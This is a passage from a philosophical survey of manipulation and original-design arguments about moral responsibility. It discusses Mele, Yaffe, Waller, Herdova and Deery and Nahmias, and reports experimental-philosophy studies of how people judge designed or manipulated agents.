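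Cases of instant agents matter because historicists disagree about how much history responsibility requires. Mele's four clauses describe a kind of past that a responsible person must not have, and an instant agent meets this condition because she has no past. Fischer and Ravizza require more. A person must take responsibility, which includes learning from experience to see herself as someone whom others may fairly praise or resent. An instant agent could start out with this view of herself, and Mele asks why it should matter where she got it.

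He supports the question with the example of Phil, who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Phil is still kind, and often spends his weekends helping a charity build houses. One night a surgeon gives him the belief that he does deserve credit for what he does. The next morning he helps build houses as usual. Few people would deny that he is responsible for that morning's work just because his belief came from a surgeon. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that Phil learned as a boy how people respond to his conduct, so he is not much like someone with no past.

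Neither Mele's condition nor Fischer and Ravizza's excuses members of the designed population, because they have no earlier values that anyone could have reversed and they learn as children that others hold them to account. The two conditions would give different results if the engineers made adults instead, perhaps with vivid memories of having lived under other governments and preferred the council. Fischer and Ravizza's condition would excuse these people when they were first made, while Mele's would not. Either way, their testimony about the other governments would be worthless, since they had never lived under them.

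### Everybody's first values

Cyr thinks ordinary childhood undermines historicism altogether. Anyone who is responsible for anything must have performed a first responsible act. She can't have been responsible for the character behind that act, or it would not have been the first. If she can be responsible anyway, Cyr argues, so can Beth, whose character is also a matter of luck. Cyr describes a boy, Tony, whose first responsible act is a kindness to his sister. Anton does the same thing and is exactly like Tony at that moment, but somebody has just given him Tony's values. Cyr sees no basis for crediting Tony but not Anton.

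Unlike a small child, Beth lost a character she had helped to shape. Cyr responds to this difference by pointing to real conversions, like those of the new parents whom hard-liners mention. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, people who love parties become hardworking and attribute the change to age or hormones, and we still hold them responsible. Cyr concludes that Beth is responsible too, but only slightly, as a child is. Suzie is responsible to the same degree, and Ann is more responsible.

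The conversions are weaker evidence against Mele than they seem, because a man who loved parties could presumably have wanted a quiet evening at his desk even in his wildest years. He therefore does not meet the first of Mele's clauses, whereas Sally could never have wanted to kill George. Mele answered Cyr in *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020), and in the 2025 paper he turns to children. Mickey is a nice little boy who is about to perform his first responsible act. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey was not yet responsible for his old values, but he had begun to shape them by noticing what happened when he behaved well or badly. The new values are very different, and without the manipulators there was little chance he would have been nasty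 that morning.

McKenna disagrees. He thinks a child's starting values are "just dumb luck", and that how she got them doesn't affect the small amount of responsibility she has when she first acts on them. Their content can matter, though, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency instead of getting it started.

Mele's verdict on Mickey seems right, but his reasons do not apply to a designed child. Suppose a designed five-year-old girl gives her brother the bigger slice of cake. Nobody erased values she had begun to shape, and she would not otherwise have been greedier, because without the engineers she would not have existed. Her undesigned twin gives away the same slice out of the same unchosen generosity. McKenna's point about content also applies to both girls. If they loved the council so much that they could not see why a boy might mind being made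 a tanner, both would be blind to a moral reason, even though nobody had planned the twin's blindness.

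## Whether it matters that a designer intended the result

The designed girl who gives her brother the bigger slice of cake differs from her undesigned twin only in that somebody wanted her to be generous. For a bypassing theorist this makes no difference. Defenders of manipulator-focused views think it does, because they hold that a person is less responsible for what she does, or not responsible at all, when another agent intended it. Theirs is the only soft-line reply that can treat the designed population differently from its undesigned twins. But it gives no reason to excuse Natalie, since nobody sent the storm that changed her.

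The idea has long existed in a loose form. William Lycan called manipulated people puppets, and Samantha Seybold has argued that nobody is responsible while someone else completely controls what she does. De Marco and Cyr, who collect these remarks, point out that they rely on an intuitive understanding of words like "puppet" and "control". Several more detailed accounts try to explain what about a designer could excuse the person she designed.

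### Being kept on course

Gideon Yaffe's 2003 argument concerns ordinary human manipulators. He imagines a jailer who shuts a prisoner in a dark room from an early age, to make him so docile that he will never help to overthrow a certain monarch. Another man grows up in similar confinement and becomes just as docile, but only through bad luck. Yaffe thinks the prisoner is less free, because his jailer *tracks* the result. If the prisoner began responding to reasons in ways the jailer disliked, the jailer would intervene to put him back on course. If the unlucky man changed in the same way, he would become a different sort of person, so in Yaffe's words "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner.

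The jailer must be both determined and able to succeed. Yaffe describes a monarch who wants to prevent a rescue at all costs but can't control his own servants, and denies that this monarch takes away the prisoner's freedom.

This explains what is disturbing about engineers who watch people and correct them, but it is less clear what it implies about engineers who finish before anyone is born. De Marco and Cyr suppose that the manipulators die as soon as they have implanted Sally's new values or assembled Ernie's zygote. They can then no longer put anyone back on course, yet readers who excuse Sally and Ernie will still excuse them. De Marco and Cyr suggest on Yaffe's behalf that a powerful enough designer does her tracking in advance, by considering whatever might lead Ernie astray and building the zygote to allow for it.

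But it is then hard to identify anyone who has fewer lives available. Once the engineers have gone, the designed girl and her twin would respond in the same way to the same circumstances, so the same lives are open to both. The engineers' planning ruled out other lives only in that they would have made a different embryo if they had foreseen trouble, and that embryo would presumably have grown into somebody else.

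Yaffe's account also needs to require that the manipulator actually do something. In a well-known type of example from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors the brain of a man, whom De Marco and Cyr call Frank, and will make him choose a certain way if he isn't going to do so by himself. Frank chooses that way without any help. Fewer lives were available to him too, but many philosophers hold him responsible, because he would have deliberated in exactly the same way if nobody had been watching. Similarly, suppose engineers found the undesigned twins already content with the council and only stood by, ready to intervene. The twins' contentment would be no less their own than it was before the engineers came.

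### Another person's plan

Robyn Repko Waller included this requirement in a principle she proposed in 2014. A person deserves less praise or blame for an action than she otherwise would if:

1. another agent effectively intends that she perform it;
2. that agent intervenes and so brings it about that she does; and
3. she did not intentionally bring it about that the agent had this intention.

An intention is effective only if the intended action occurs. Waller allows a stricter reading, on which the agent must also bring the action about intentionally and not by a fluke. Under the third clause, someone who pays a hypnotist to give him the nerve to insult his father-in-law is not excused.

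On this principle, Ernie is less to blame than Bernie, because Diana planned what Ernie did and nobody planned what Bernie did. The principle has a much smaller effect on the designed population, because its engineers planned only one part of people's lives. When the tanner's sister speaks up for the council, she may deserve less credit or blame than her twin. When she cheats her brother out of his share of the house, she is fully to blame, unless the engineers intended that too.

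People intend things for one another all the time, which is a problem for the principle. Suppose a friend notices that Carl is cranky and suggests that he eat a chocolate bar, and he does. The friend intended this and brought it about, so the principle implies that Carl is less to blame for breaking his resolution. Waller replies that the reduction may be very small. De Marco and Cyr object that the principle gives no reason why it should be small for Carl and large for Ernie. Waller answers that Diana's intention covers everything Ernie will ever do, while the friend's covers only one act. But if Diana had cared only about the theft, readers probably would not blame Ernie much more for stealing the wallet.

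Eric Christian Barnes made a related proposal about creativity in 2015. In his sense, a person's idea is creative if their community did not give them the idea by communicating it. Under his Potential Creativity Condition, a person acts freely only if, in at least one nearby possible world, which may be the actual one, they act in a way that their community has not communicated to them. A nearby world differs from ours only in limited respects that could affect what the person does. To communicate an action to someone, a member of their community must grasp the idea of it, intend them to grasp it too, and do something that transmits it.

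Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes how he thinks and behaves. On this view, Ernie can never be creative, because Diana thought of everything he does before he did, while Bernie can. De Marco and Cyr are not convinced that she communicates anything. Barnes says that dropping hints does not count as communication, and it is hard to see why assembling a zygote should. There also seems to be a nearby possible world in which Diana never decides to design anybody, and in that world Ernie can be creative.

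Even if Barnes can answer these objections, his condition hardly affects the designed population. The engineers chose these people's values but not their actions. A designed child could invent a card game, or a way of curing hides, that no engineer had thought of, and one such possibility is enough to meet the condition.

### Six marks of a tool

In *The importance of being Ernie* (2021), Marcela Herdova argues that we judge Ernie unfree because his actions are merely an extension of Diana's. He is like a tool that she uses for her own purposes. Herdova does not define a tool. She lists six typical marks of being one, which De Marco and Cyr quote, and holds that someone who has enough of them is less free and responsible, or not free and responsible at all:

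- The user intentionally ensures that he acts in certain ways, covertly and without his consent, and not merely by omitting to do something.
- The user has an interest in his acting in these ways.
- If the user had not intentionally brought this about, he would not have acted in these ways or had the psychology he has, and in some cases he would not have existed.
- If the user had wanted him to do or think something else, he would have done so.
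- The user intentionally bypasses his rational faculties, or puts him in a situation where they recommend only one course, or gives him exactly the faculties that suit her own ends.
- The relationship is one-way. He does not shape the user's behaviour or psychology, or even allow her to do what she does.

Ernie has all six marks. Whether designed people do depends on facts about their engineers not yet discussed. If the engineers worked for the council and wanted contented subjects to keep it in power, the designed people have nearly every mark. If the engineers told people about the design, it was not covert. If they were parents who expected to gain nothing and thought that contented children would have better lives, it seems wrong to call the children tools.

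However, the children could be exactly alike in all these cases. The engineers' motives affect how we should judge the engineers. But suppose a designed official takes a bribe to give a boy a better trade. It would be strange to blame the official more if his engineers had been kind than if they had been self-serving.

### Where an action has its source

Deery and Nahmias gave the most precise account in 2017, some years before they argued that no designer could predict everything. They use an "interventionist" theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving its own causes and the surrounding circumstances alone, would reliably change the second. By that test, Diana's decision and Ernie's decision both caused the theft. Deery and Nahmias ask which of the two is its *causal source*.

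Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, quote the definition in full. Suppose two causes contribute to one result. The first has the stronger relation to the result if it meets both of these conditions:

1. *With the circumstances held fixed*, it predicts the result under a wider range of changes to itself than the other cause does under changes to itself.
2. *When the circumstances change*, it predicts the result across a wider range of those changes than the other cause does.

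The causal source is the cause with the strongest relation to the result. Deery and Nahmias add that a person is responsible for an action only if its causal source lies in her own psychology, although they sometimes speak of reduced responsibility instead.

Tierney and Glick call the first condition reliability and the second stability. A champion darts player's aim is reliable because she will probably hit whichever number she decides on. A shot to the heart is a more stable cause of death than a shot to the leg, since a victim shot in the leg may survive if a doctor is nearby. In Deery and Nahmias's example, Ernie has just decided to steal the wallet when his sister messages him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud of her that he forgets the wallet and walks away. In those circumstances his decision would not have led to a theft, but Diana's would have, because she would have foreseen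 the message and designed the zygote differently.

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. An engineer designing a woman called Vera can give her any of five attitudes to the council: devotion, approval, indifference, dislike or hatred. He chooses approval. Vera would have grown up with whichever attitude he chose, so his choice predicts her attitude in all five cases. She also judges for herself how well the council governs. Her attitude would follow four of the five verdicts she might reach, but if she judged the council wicked, she could only dislike it, not hate it.

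Suppose her circumstances might have differed in ten ways, such as a bad harvest, her brother's arrest or a long illness. The engineer foresaw nine of them and would have adjusted the design so that she still approved. Her own judgement would have guided her attitude in only six, because in the other four grief, fear or exhaustion would have guided it instead.

| Cause of Vera's attitude | Settings in which it predicts her attitude | Changes of circumstance in which it still does |
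|---|---|---|
| Vera's own judgement | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Engineer who foresees nine changes | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Engineer who foresees three changes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Engineer who foresees three changes and has a poor technique | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 |

The engineer who foresees nine changes is ahead of Vera in both columns, so he is the source of her approval and she is not responsible for it, or not fully. If he foresees only three changes, each of them is ahead in one column. Neither relation is then stronger than the other, so neither counts as the source under the definition. Vera becomes the source only if the engineer's technique is also poor, so that he can reliably produce only three of the five attitudes.

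Vera is the same in every row. Her judgement guides her attitude equally well in each, and she becomes responsible only because her engineer becomes less competent. Deery and Nahmias would probably accept this, since they hold that a Diana who can't predict the theft can't form an effective intention to bring it about. De Marco and Cyr think this requirement is too strict, because people often form and carry out long-term intentions without being able to predict everything that might interfere.

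### Bosses, assassins and potholes

The split result for the engineer who foresees three changes is an example of a problem that Tierney and Glick think affects the whole account. They describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the man's dinner on a Thursday, and does. Her decision is the more reliable cause, because the murder would have changed if she had chosen another method or day, while the boss decided little more than whom to hire. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause. Rain or a favourite film on television might keep an assassin at home if she were killing for practice, but not if she had a contract. And if she failed, the boss could hire another.

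If an action has a source only when one cause ranks highest on both criteria, then neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible for the murder, which is absurd. Tierney and Glick consider several ways to avoid this result.

One repair is to say that winning on either count is enough. The boss and the assassin are then both responsible, as they should be. But Deery and Nahmias concede that Ernie's decision is just as reliable a cause of the theft as Diana's. Ernie would then also be a source of the theft and responsible for it like anyone else, which turns a soft-line reply into a hard-line one.

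Another option is to let one condition decide whenever the two conflict. The boss then escapes blame if reliability decides, and the assassin escapes it if stability does. Stability can even pick out something that is not a person as the source. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and the pothole would have led to a crash in a wider range of conditions than his inattention would. If stability decides, the pothole is the source of the crash and the driver is not responsible. Saying that the pothole only reduces his blame doesn't help much, because careless drivers who crash usually hit something, so the same reasoning could reduce the blame for most of them.

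One might also reply that the boss's order is among the assassin's reasons, so her decision already includes it and is as stable as his. But she would then be the only source, and the boss would again escape responsibility. Tierney and Glick add that if we decide what to include in each decision by asking who seems responsible, we can't then use the account to determine who is responsible.

The last repair treats being a source as a matter of degree, so that each person is responsible in proportion to the strength of her own connection to the result. This works for the boss and the assassin. But Ernie's connection to his theft is as strong as Bernie's is to his. Diana's connection to Ernie's theft is stronger, but that doesn't reduce Ernie's responsibility unless everyone's shares have to add up to a fixed total. Tierney and Glick see no reason to think they do, since several people can each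 be fully responsible for something they did together.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the account to distinguish designed people from their undesigned twins. Vera's twin would also score four out of five and six out of ten. The account makes Vera less responsible than her twin only by comparing her with an engineer, and that comparison doesn't show that her own judgement fails to do anything for her. Tierney and Glick think the account is better suited to finding the most effective place to intervene. For example, the best way to prevent the next crash might be to fill in the pothole, whoever was to blame for the last one. Likewise, anyone who wanted Vera to grow up disliking the council would have done better to persuade her engineer than to wait and argue with her.

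### When the plan goes wrong

De Marco and Cyr test manipulator-focused views with a series of stories in which manipulators get something they did not want. Most are about Sally, the gentle woman whom psychologists turned into a killer overnight:

- Sally kills George as planned, but another neighbour, Henry, sees her disposing of the body, so she kills him too. The psychologists had not foreseen this.
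- The psychologists make a slight mistake, and Sally kills Henry instead of George.
- The psychologists have the wrong address. They meant to change a woman called Hallie, who was supposed to kill somebody else.
- The psychologists wanted to produce someone who would bake her neighbour a pie, and they bungled it so badly that Sally became a murderer.

Readers who excused Sally in the original story will probably excuse her in all of these. But no manipulator intended these killings or communicated the idea of them, so neither Waller's principle nor Barnes's condition excuses her. For the killing of the witness, at most two of Herdova's marks remain, namely that Sally would have acted differently if the psychologists had wanted her to, and that the relationship is one-way. The same is true of Frank and the neuroscientist who never touches him. Saying that victims are less responsible the more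 closely their acts resemble what the manipulator wanted doesn't solve the problem, because Sally would then be more responsible for the murder if the psychologists had wanted a pie. Yaffe's account can explain more of these cases, because the psychologists may have tracked the kinds of reasons Sally responds to without planning each act, but it hardly helps explain the case where they wanted a pie.

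In other stories, the manipulator succeeds by luck. A novice neurosurgeon manages to turn a woman called Nelida into a killer, as he intended, but most of his next patients die on the operating table and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Nelida kills her neighbour. Because she deliberated properly and is an excellent shot, her decision has a far stronger relation to the killing than the surgeon's decision does. Deery and Nahmias's account therefore makes her the source, although she seems no more to blame than Sally. Waller can excuse her on the looser reading of "effective".

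De Marco and Cyr also describe Mac, who is driving a truck carrying a machine that rewrites people's values by radio. He runs over a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal hits Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version, Mac has never heard of Claudia. In another, he was driving to her house to rewrite her values in this same way, and when he learns that it has already happened, he sits back and waits. He would have sent the signal later if it had missed her, so in this version his intention is a stable cause of the murder. Deery and Nahmias's account may therefore excuse Claudia only in the second version, although the same accident changed her in the same way in both.

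These stories are good evidence that Sally, Nelida and Claudia are excused because their values were suddenly replaced, not because of what anyone intended. But they are all stories of mid-life manipulation, and failed plans seem to matter more in original design. Like Kearns, Schlosser thinks that readers with no settled view about determinism may well hold Ernie responsible once he departs from Diana's plan. Hardly anyone would hold Sally responsible for killing the witness. Or suppose that Diana puts the zygote in the wrong woman, and it grows into a man who steals a bicycle on another continent. His odd origin seems no more relevant to his guilt than a failure of his parents' contraception would be.

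If these reactions are right, there may be two separate excuses. Sally's excuse is that something replaced her values, whether or not the change went as anyone planned. Ernie's excuse, if he has one, is that his life followed somebody else's plan, so he loses that excuse if the plan fails. De Marco and Cyr note in their survey that one can take a soft line on some cases and a hard line on others. Philosophers can also take a bypassing view of the rewritten population and a manipulator-focused view of the designed one. Most of the counterexamples would then be irrelevant, but the manipulator-focused view would rest almost entirely on intuitions about Ernie, which many compatibilists don't share.

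### Approval as a target and as a by-product

If only planned results give people an excuse, it matters what the engineers were trying to achieve. Suppose two teams of engineers give children the same strong liking for order. One team does it because orderly people will approve of the council. The other does it to reduce knife fights in a crowded city, since orderly people fight less. The second team's children also grow up to approve of the council, but as a by-product the engineers never considered.

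By Waller's principle, the children designed for approval deserve less credit or blame than usual for supporting the council, while the children designed for peace deserve the full amount. The reverse is true for keeping their tempers. The team that worried about knives has no interest in what anyone thinks of the council, so one of Herdova's marks is missing. The team also does not track approval in Yaffe's sense, because it would change the design if its children seemed likely to carry knives, but not if they seemed likely to grow up hating the council.

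Deery and Nahmias's definition does not mention intentions, so an unintended by-product can have its causal source in someone else's choice. In De Marco and Cyr's example, Joe washes the dishes without knowing that he is diverting hot water from Rachel's shower, and his choice may well be the causal source of her cold shower. But a by-product is usually less stable than an intended result. If a grain shortage would turn the children against the council, engineers who wanted approval and foresaw the shortage would have strengthened the children's liking for order until their approval survived it, whereas engineers who wanted peace would have had no reason to do so as long as the children stayed peaceful.

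The best reason for thinking that an intention matters, it seems to me, is that people who want a result make up for whatever would otherwise prevent it, and bad government by the council might prevent approval of it. But then the compensation matters, not the wish behind it. If the team that wanted approval foresaw nothing, made no adjustments and did exactly what the other team did, its wish would have no more effect than that of Fischer's parents, who hoped for a thief and got one. It would be hard to believe that one group of children was less responsible for supporting the council when both had the same liking for order and had acquired it by the same procedure.

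### Designers that intend nothing

Suppose a company lets a computer program choose children's starting values. The program is scored on how satisfied the resulting adults say they are. It tries thousands of combinations, on successive generations or in simulations, and keeps those that raise the score. Eventually it settles on values that lead children to like being told their trade at fifteen. Nobody at the company had thought about trades or the council. The question is whether the program is a designer, like the engineers, or a blind cause, like the climate and the accidents that produced the undesigned twins.

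Waller and Barnes would have to call the program a blind cause, unless it has intentions of its own or carries out somebody else's. Yaffe would not, because he argues that a robotic tutor can track how someone responds to reasons without having an intention, or even being able to form one. The program fits his description in much the same way, because it discards any combination of values that lowers the score. It may also be a causal source by Deery and Nahmias's definition. If the company had set a different target, the program would have produced different people, and if circumstances had changed, it would have found another way to reach the same score.

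The algorithms that choose what people see on social media already raise a similar question. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who has spent all her recent evenings at home. She scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties, becomes dissatisfied with her life, sees an advertisement for a ticket seller and buys two tickets to hear a band she vaguely likes. The algorithm had learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs, especially in the evening.

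On the standard accounts, Alice is a victim of manipulation only if someone has an intention or a similar attitude, and Graff finds it hard to say who does. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and companies control their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence of what they intend. The employees may all be able to truthfully deny that they intended the effect or could have foreseen it. The remaining possibility is that the algorithm has intentions, but this claim is so controversial that Graff advises critics of social media not to rely on it.

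Graff considers a test from Pepp and colleagues that doesn't depend on intentions. Under this test, something that influences a person counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence them in that way partly explains why it occurs. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert while she was feeling low. Her mood might have affected her answer just as much, but it would not explain his message, which he would have sent anyway. Her mood does help explain why the advertisement appeared when it did. The program that designs children also meets this condition, since the children like being told their trade because their liking it raises the score.

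The climate does not pass the test, since storms do not occur because of their effect on people's opinions. But part of the undesigned twins' history might pass. If settlements with miserable customs tended to break up, the surviving customs lasted partly because they kept people content, although nobody chose them for that reason. This selection is slower and much less thorough than the program, but differs from it only in degree.

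Graff does not adopt the test, because it is often impossible to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. Graff holds instead that an online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained from it. This standard is useful for judging the company, which can be negligent without intending anything. It does not settle whether Alice is responsible for buying the tickets, or whether the program's children are responsible for supporting the council.

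A manipulator-focused theorist has to choose between two awkward answers about these children. If she requires an intention, they are fully responsible, but children whom engineers deliberately made in exactly the same way are not. Engineers could then restore people's responsibility by handing the work to a program and not asking what it was likely to produce. If she follows Yaffe and says that tracking is enough, she avoids this result, but she can no longer say that designed people are excused because they are subject to another person's will. She also has to say how much tracking is required, since the customs that shaped the undesigned twins may have involved a little.

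## What experiments show about these judgements

Manipulator-focused views depend on the intuition that Ernie is less to blame than Bernie, and philosophers disagree about how many people share it. Experimental philosophers test such claims by giving people short stories and asking them to rate the characters. Most of these stories are about people who already existed when someone interfered with them. Only the studies of original design directly test judgements about people designed from the start.

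### A goddess makes a zygote

In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested versions of Mele's story. For the first study, Cova recruited 705 people online and kept the 532 who passed checks on comprehension and attention. Each read one story. In one, a goddess called Diane makes a zygote, knowing for certain that it will grow into Bill and that on his thirtieth birthday Bill will kill his aunt to inherit early. In another, she puts the chance of the killing at 95 per cent. In the third, Bill's parents conceive him in the ordinary way, without Diane. Other participants read versions in which Bill uses an inheritance to found a homeless shelter. In every version, Bill is as rational and self-controlled as other people and acts on his deeply held values.

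Participants rated how far they agreed, from −3 to 3, that Bill is morally responsible, that he deserves blame or praise, and that he deserves punishment or credit. The averages of the three answers were:

| Story | Bill kills his aunt | Bill founds a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Diane makes him and is certain | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| Diane makes him and is 95 per cent sure | 2.23 | 1.87 |
| Diane does not make him | 2.73 | 1.82 |

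Of the participants who read that Diane made Bill and was certain he would kill, 88 per cent rated his responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. Cova concludes that most people don't have the intuition that Mele's argument starts from. But participants did hold the designed killer less responsible than the ordinary one. The difference was about 0.7 on Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minority does seem to react as Mele's argument requires, since answers about the designed killer varied more than twice as much, and 14 per cent of participants did not rate him above the midpoint, against 2 per cent for the ordinary killer.

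For Patrick Todd's weaker argument to work, blame need only be reduced, not eliminated, but determinism must be what reduces it. The killing results support the first claim. Cova denies the second, because the overall ratings did not differ significantly between the story in which Diane was certain and the one in which she was 95 per cent sure. This denial is a little too strong, because answers to the question about blame alone did differ. The average was 1.74 when Diane was certain, 2.28 when she was 95 per cent sure and 2.76 when she hadn't made Bill, and all three differed significantly. Diane's certainty seems to have made some difference, but so did her having made Bill, even when she wasn't certain.

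A second study had 1,111 participants after exclusions. In it, Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. Cova varied separately whether Diane made Bill and whether she could foresee his choice with certainty or gave it a 67 per cent chance. This allows a close comparison between a designed Bill and an undesigned one whose choices Diane can foresee with equal certainty. For keeping the wallet, the designed Bill scored 0.85 and the undesigned one 0.92, which is not a significant difference.

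Cova suspected that people partly blame a goddess who could have intervened, even if she only watches, and gave another 255 people a story with no goddess. Their rating for keeping the wallet was 1.25, so *d* for the comparison with the designed man is about 0.3. If Cova is right, most of that small effect comes from the goddess's presence in the story, and very little comes from her making Bill.

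The results for good deeds matter more for a population designed to be contented, and they are more mixed than Cova's summary suggests. Overall ratings for returning the wallet did not differ significantly between the designed man and the others. But on the single question about moral responsibility, Bill scored 2.08 out of 3 in both stories in which Diane made him, and 2.49 and 2.46 in the two in which she didn't. Participants held the designed man slightly less responsible for his honesty, however well Diane could predict it, though their rating was still high.

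Cova expected design to matter mainly for bad deeds. Earlier research suggests that people believe everyone is good deep down, so a man built to murder may not seem to act from his real self. The answers about the killing fit this explanation. Participants agreed less that the designed killer did what he really wanted deep down, and this statistically accounted for part of the drop in how responsible they judged him to be. The answers about returning the wallet fit the explanation less well.

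Some participants also seem not to have accepted Cova's stipulation that Bill had ordinary self-control. Of those who read about the designed killer, 18 per cent agreed that he had no control over the killing, against 1 per cent for the ordinary killer. Participants who thought this were not comparing two men with the same psychology, so their lower ratings are poor evidence that a person's origin matters in itself.

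### Raising a child for a purpose

In other experiments somebody shapes a child, as in Pereboom's Case 3. In Sripada (2012), a Dr. Z takes a baby from an orphanage and scripts his childhood so that he will grow up wanting to kill a Mrs. White. Participants held this man less responsible than a man on whom Dr. Z never carried out the plan. But when Sripada added that the manipulated man had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about White and had values of his own, most participants said he killed her of his own free will.

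Cova used this fuller version in a pilot study of 391 people and added one in which Dr. Z raises the child to save White. For the killing, the average responsibility rating was 1.29 with Dr. Z and 2.61 without him, so *d* is about 1.3. For the rescue, the ratings were 1.31 and 1.44. The scripted childhood reduced responsibility for murder more than the designed zygote did, which suggests that people see original design as less serious interference. But the stories differ in other ways, since Dr. Z hates his target and has already raised five other children as killers.

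In *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney asked whether it matters how many people somebody has manipulated. In their experiment, Katie kills Mr. Plum because of a selfish upbringing that she could not have prevented. Some participants read that upbringing determines only Katie's actions, and others read that it determines everybody's. Two other versions replace the upbringing with the past and the laws of nature. Latham and Tierney recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 273, who rated Katie's responsibility and free will from 1 to 7.

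Participants rated Katie lower when she was the exception (4.83, averaged over both questions) than when everybody was like her (5.67), a difference of about *d* = 0.65. Ratings did not differ significantly between upbringing and the laws of nature. Even when she was the only manipulated person, Katie scored 5.41 for responsibility, well above the midpoint of 4.

A follow-up, *Freedom, moral responsibility, and the failure of universal defeat* (Latham, Tierney and Varga, 2023), also varied whether the manipulator intended what the manipulated person did. The number of people affected made a difference whether or not the manipulator intended the action. The manipulator's intention changed the size of that difference for ratings of free will, but not for ratings of responsibility.

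If these results carry over to original design, we would expect people to excuse Ernie, who is the only one of his kind, more readily than a member of a designed population. But the Katie experiment is weak evidence about design. Nobody in it intends her to kill Plum, and many people would consider it normal for everybody's upbringing to determine their actions, as it does in one of the stories. Participants who read that Katie differed from everyone else may have assumed that something was wrong with her.

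It is also hard to see why the number of designed people should matter. Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, argue that our practices of holding people responsible distinguish conditions that affect everyone from those that affect only a few. On views that follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson, such practices are closely tied to what responsibility is. Hill, in *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, grants that existing versions of hard determinism (the view that determinism is true and rules out responsibility) are vulnerable to this objection, and proposes a new version based on Strawson's commitments. But if the objection is a claim about what people deserve, it oddly implies that the tanner's sister would be less to blame for cheating him if all the other designed people had emigrated.

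### Changing people who already exist

The most systematic experiments concern adults. Murray and Lombrozo ran seven experiments using the same six stories, each with 480 participants recruited online. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee that makes him want to kill somebody. The businessman jumps up and knocks the table over, and Cedric, sitting opposite, hits his head and dies, as the tourist planned. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman decides to kill Cedric to avoid being scalded.

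Murray and Lombrozo then separated the features in which these versions differ. Participants rated the businessman's causal role, free will, responsibility and blame from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four. His rating did not fall significantly merely because a human being rather than a pigeon dropped the object, because the tourist dropped it on purpose, or because the tourist foresaw what the businessman would do. Three other features did lower it. These are the averages over all six stories when the second person, here the businessman, intended the death:

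| What the first person adds | Second person's rating without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Intending the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Achieving this by drugs or similar means | 5.42 | 3.63 |

An effective intention therefore has a modest effect, with *d* between about 0.2 and 0.4. Drugs and subliminal signals, which bypass the victim's normal reasoning, have a very large effect, about 1.2, and are the only methods that bring the rating below the midpoint. Murray and Lombrozo infer that ordinary judgement doesn't support both premises of the manipulation argument, because people excuse the victim when somebody bypasses his reasoning, and determinism by itself doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning.

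They also found that part of the effect of intentions does not depend on manipulation. Participants rated the tourist as less responsible when the businessman also intended the death, although the businessman acted later and could not have influenced the tourist. People seem to reduce one person's responsibility when somebody else in the chain wanted the same result. This is awkward for manipulator-focused theorists who cite the experiments in support. Bypassing, by contrast, affected ratings of the victim much more than the victim's state of mind affected ratings of the manipulator.

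De Marco and Cyr object to using the contrast between the story of the tourist with the pill and the story of the pigeon as evidence that manipulators matter. The drug makes a presumably normal man "desperately want to kill someone", whereas the man in the pigeon story was already someone who would rather kill than be scalded. The stories therefore differ in how much the businessman changes as well as in whether anybody manipulates him. The same problem affects the test of bypassing, since the story without the drug again uses a man who would kill to avoid a scalding. A better test would also include a story in which the pill falls into the coffee by accident.

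Other researchers have run similar experiments, with conflicting results. Feltz (2013), as Murray and Lombrozo report, found that people excused a man much less when a brain tumour, rather than another person, caused his action. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* mentions unpublished work in which Gunnar Björnsson found that an infection lowered ratings of freedom and responsibility as much as a manipulator did. Björnsson's result favours the bypassing view of Natalie and her storm, and Feltz's favours the view that she has less of an excuse than Sally.

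Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* tested manipulation that did not involve changing the manipulated people's values. In the first study, 78 people read about a government that causes a food shortage, after which hungry workers raid a village and kill its inhabitants. Average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 when the government had caused the shortage to provoke the raid, and 5.32 when it had caused the shortage by accident (*d* = 0.62). In both versions, the workers knew nothing of the government's plans.

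In the second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted a raid, but the workers attacked either the village it had in mind or a different one. Agreement that the workers should be blamed was 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other, a small difference (*d* = 0.22). Participants blamed the government equally in both versions, which counts against the suggestion that people excuse victims because they have no blame left after blaming the manipulator.

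This result gives some support to the idea that a failed plan is less of an excuse. It hardly settles the case of Sally, who kills a witness the psychologists never thought about. As De Marco and Cyr point out, the difference is small and none of the workers undergoes a radical reversal of values. Hunger gave the workers a reason to steal food, but they presumably cared about the same things as before. The study shows even less about designed people, whose values are exactly what their engineers chose.

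### How much weight the answers can bear

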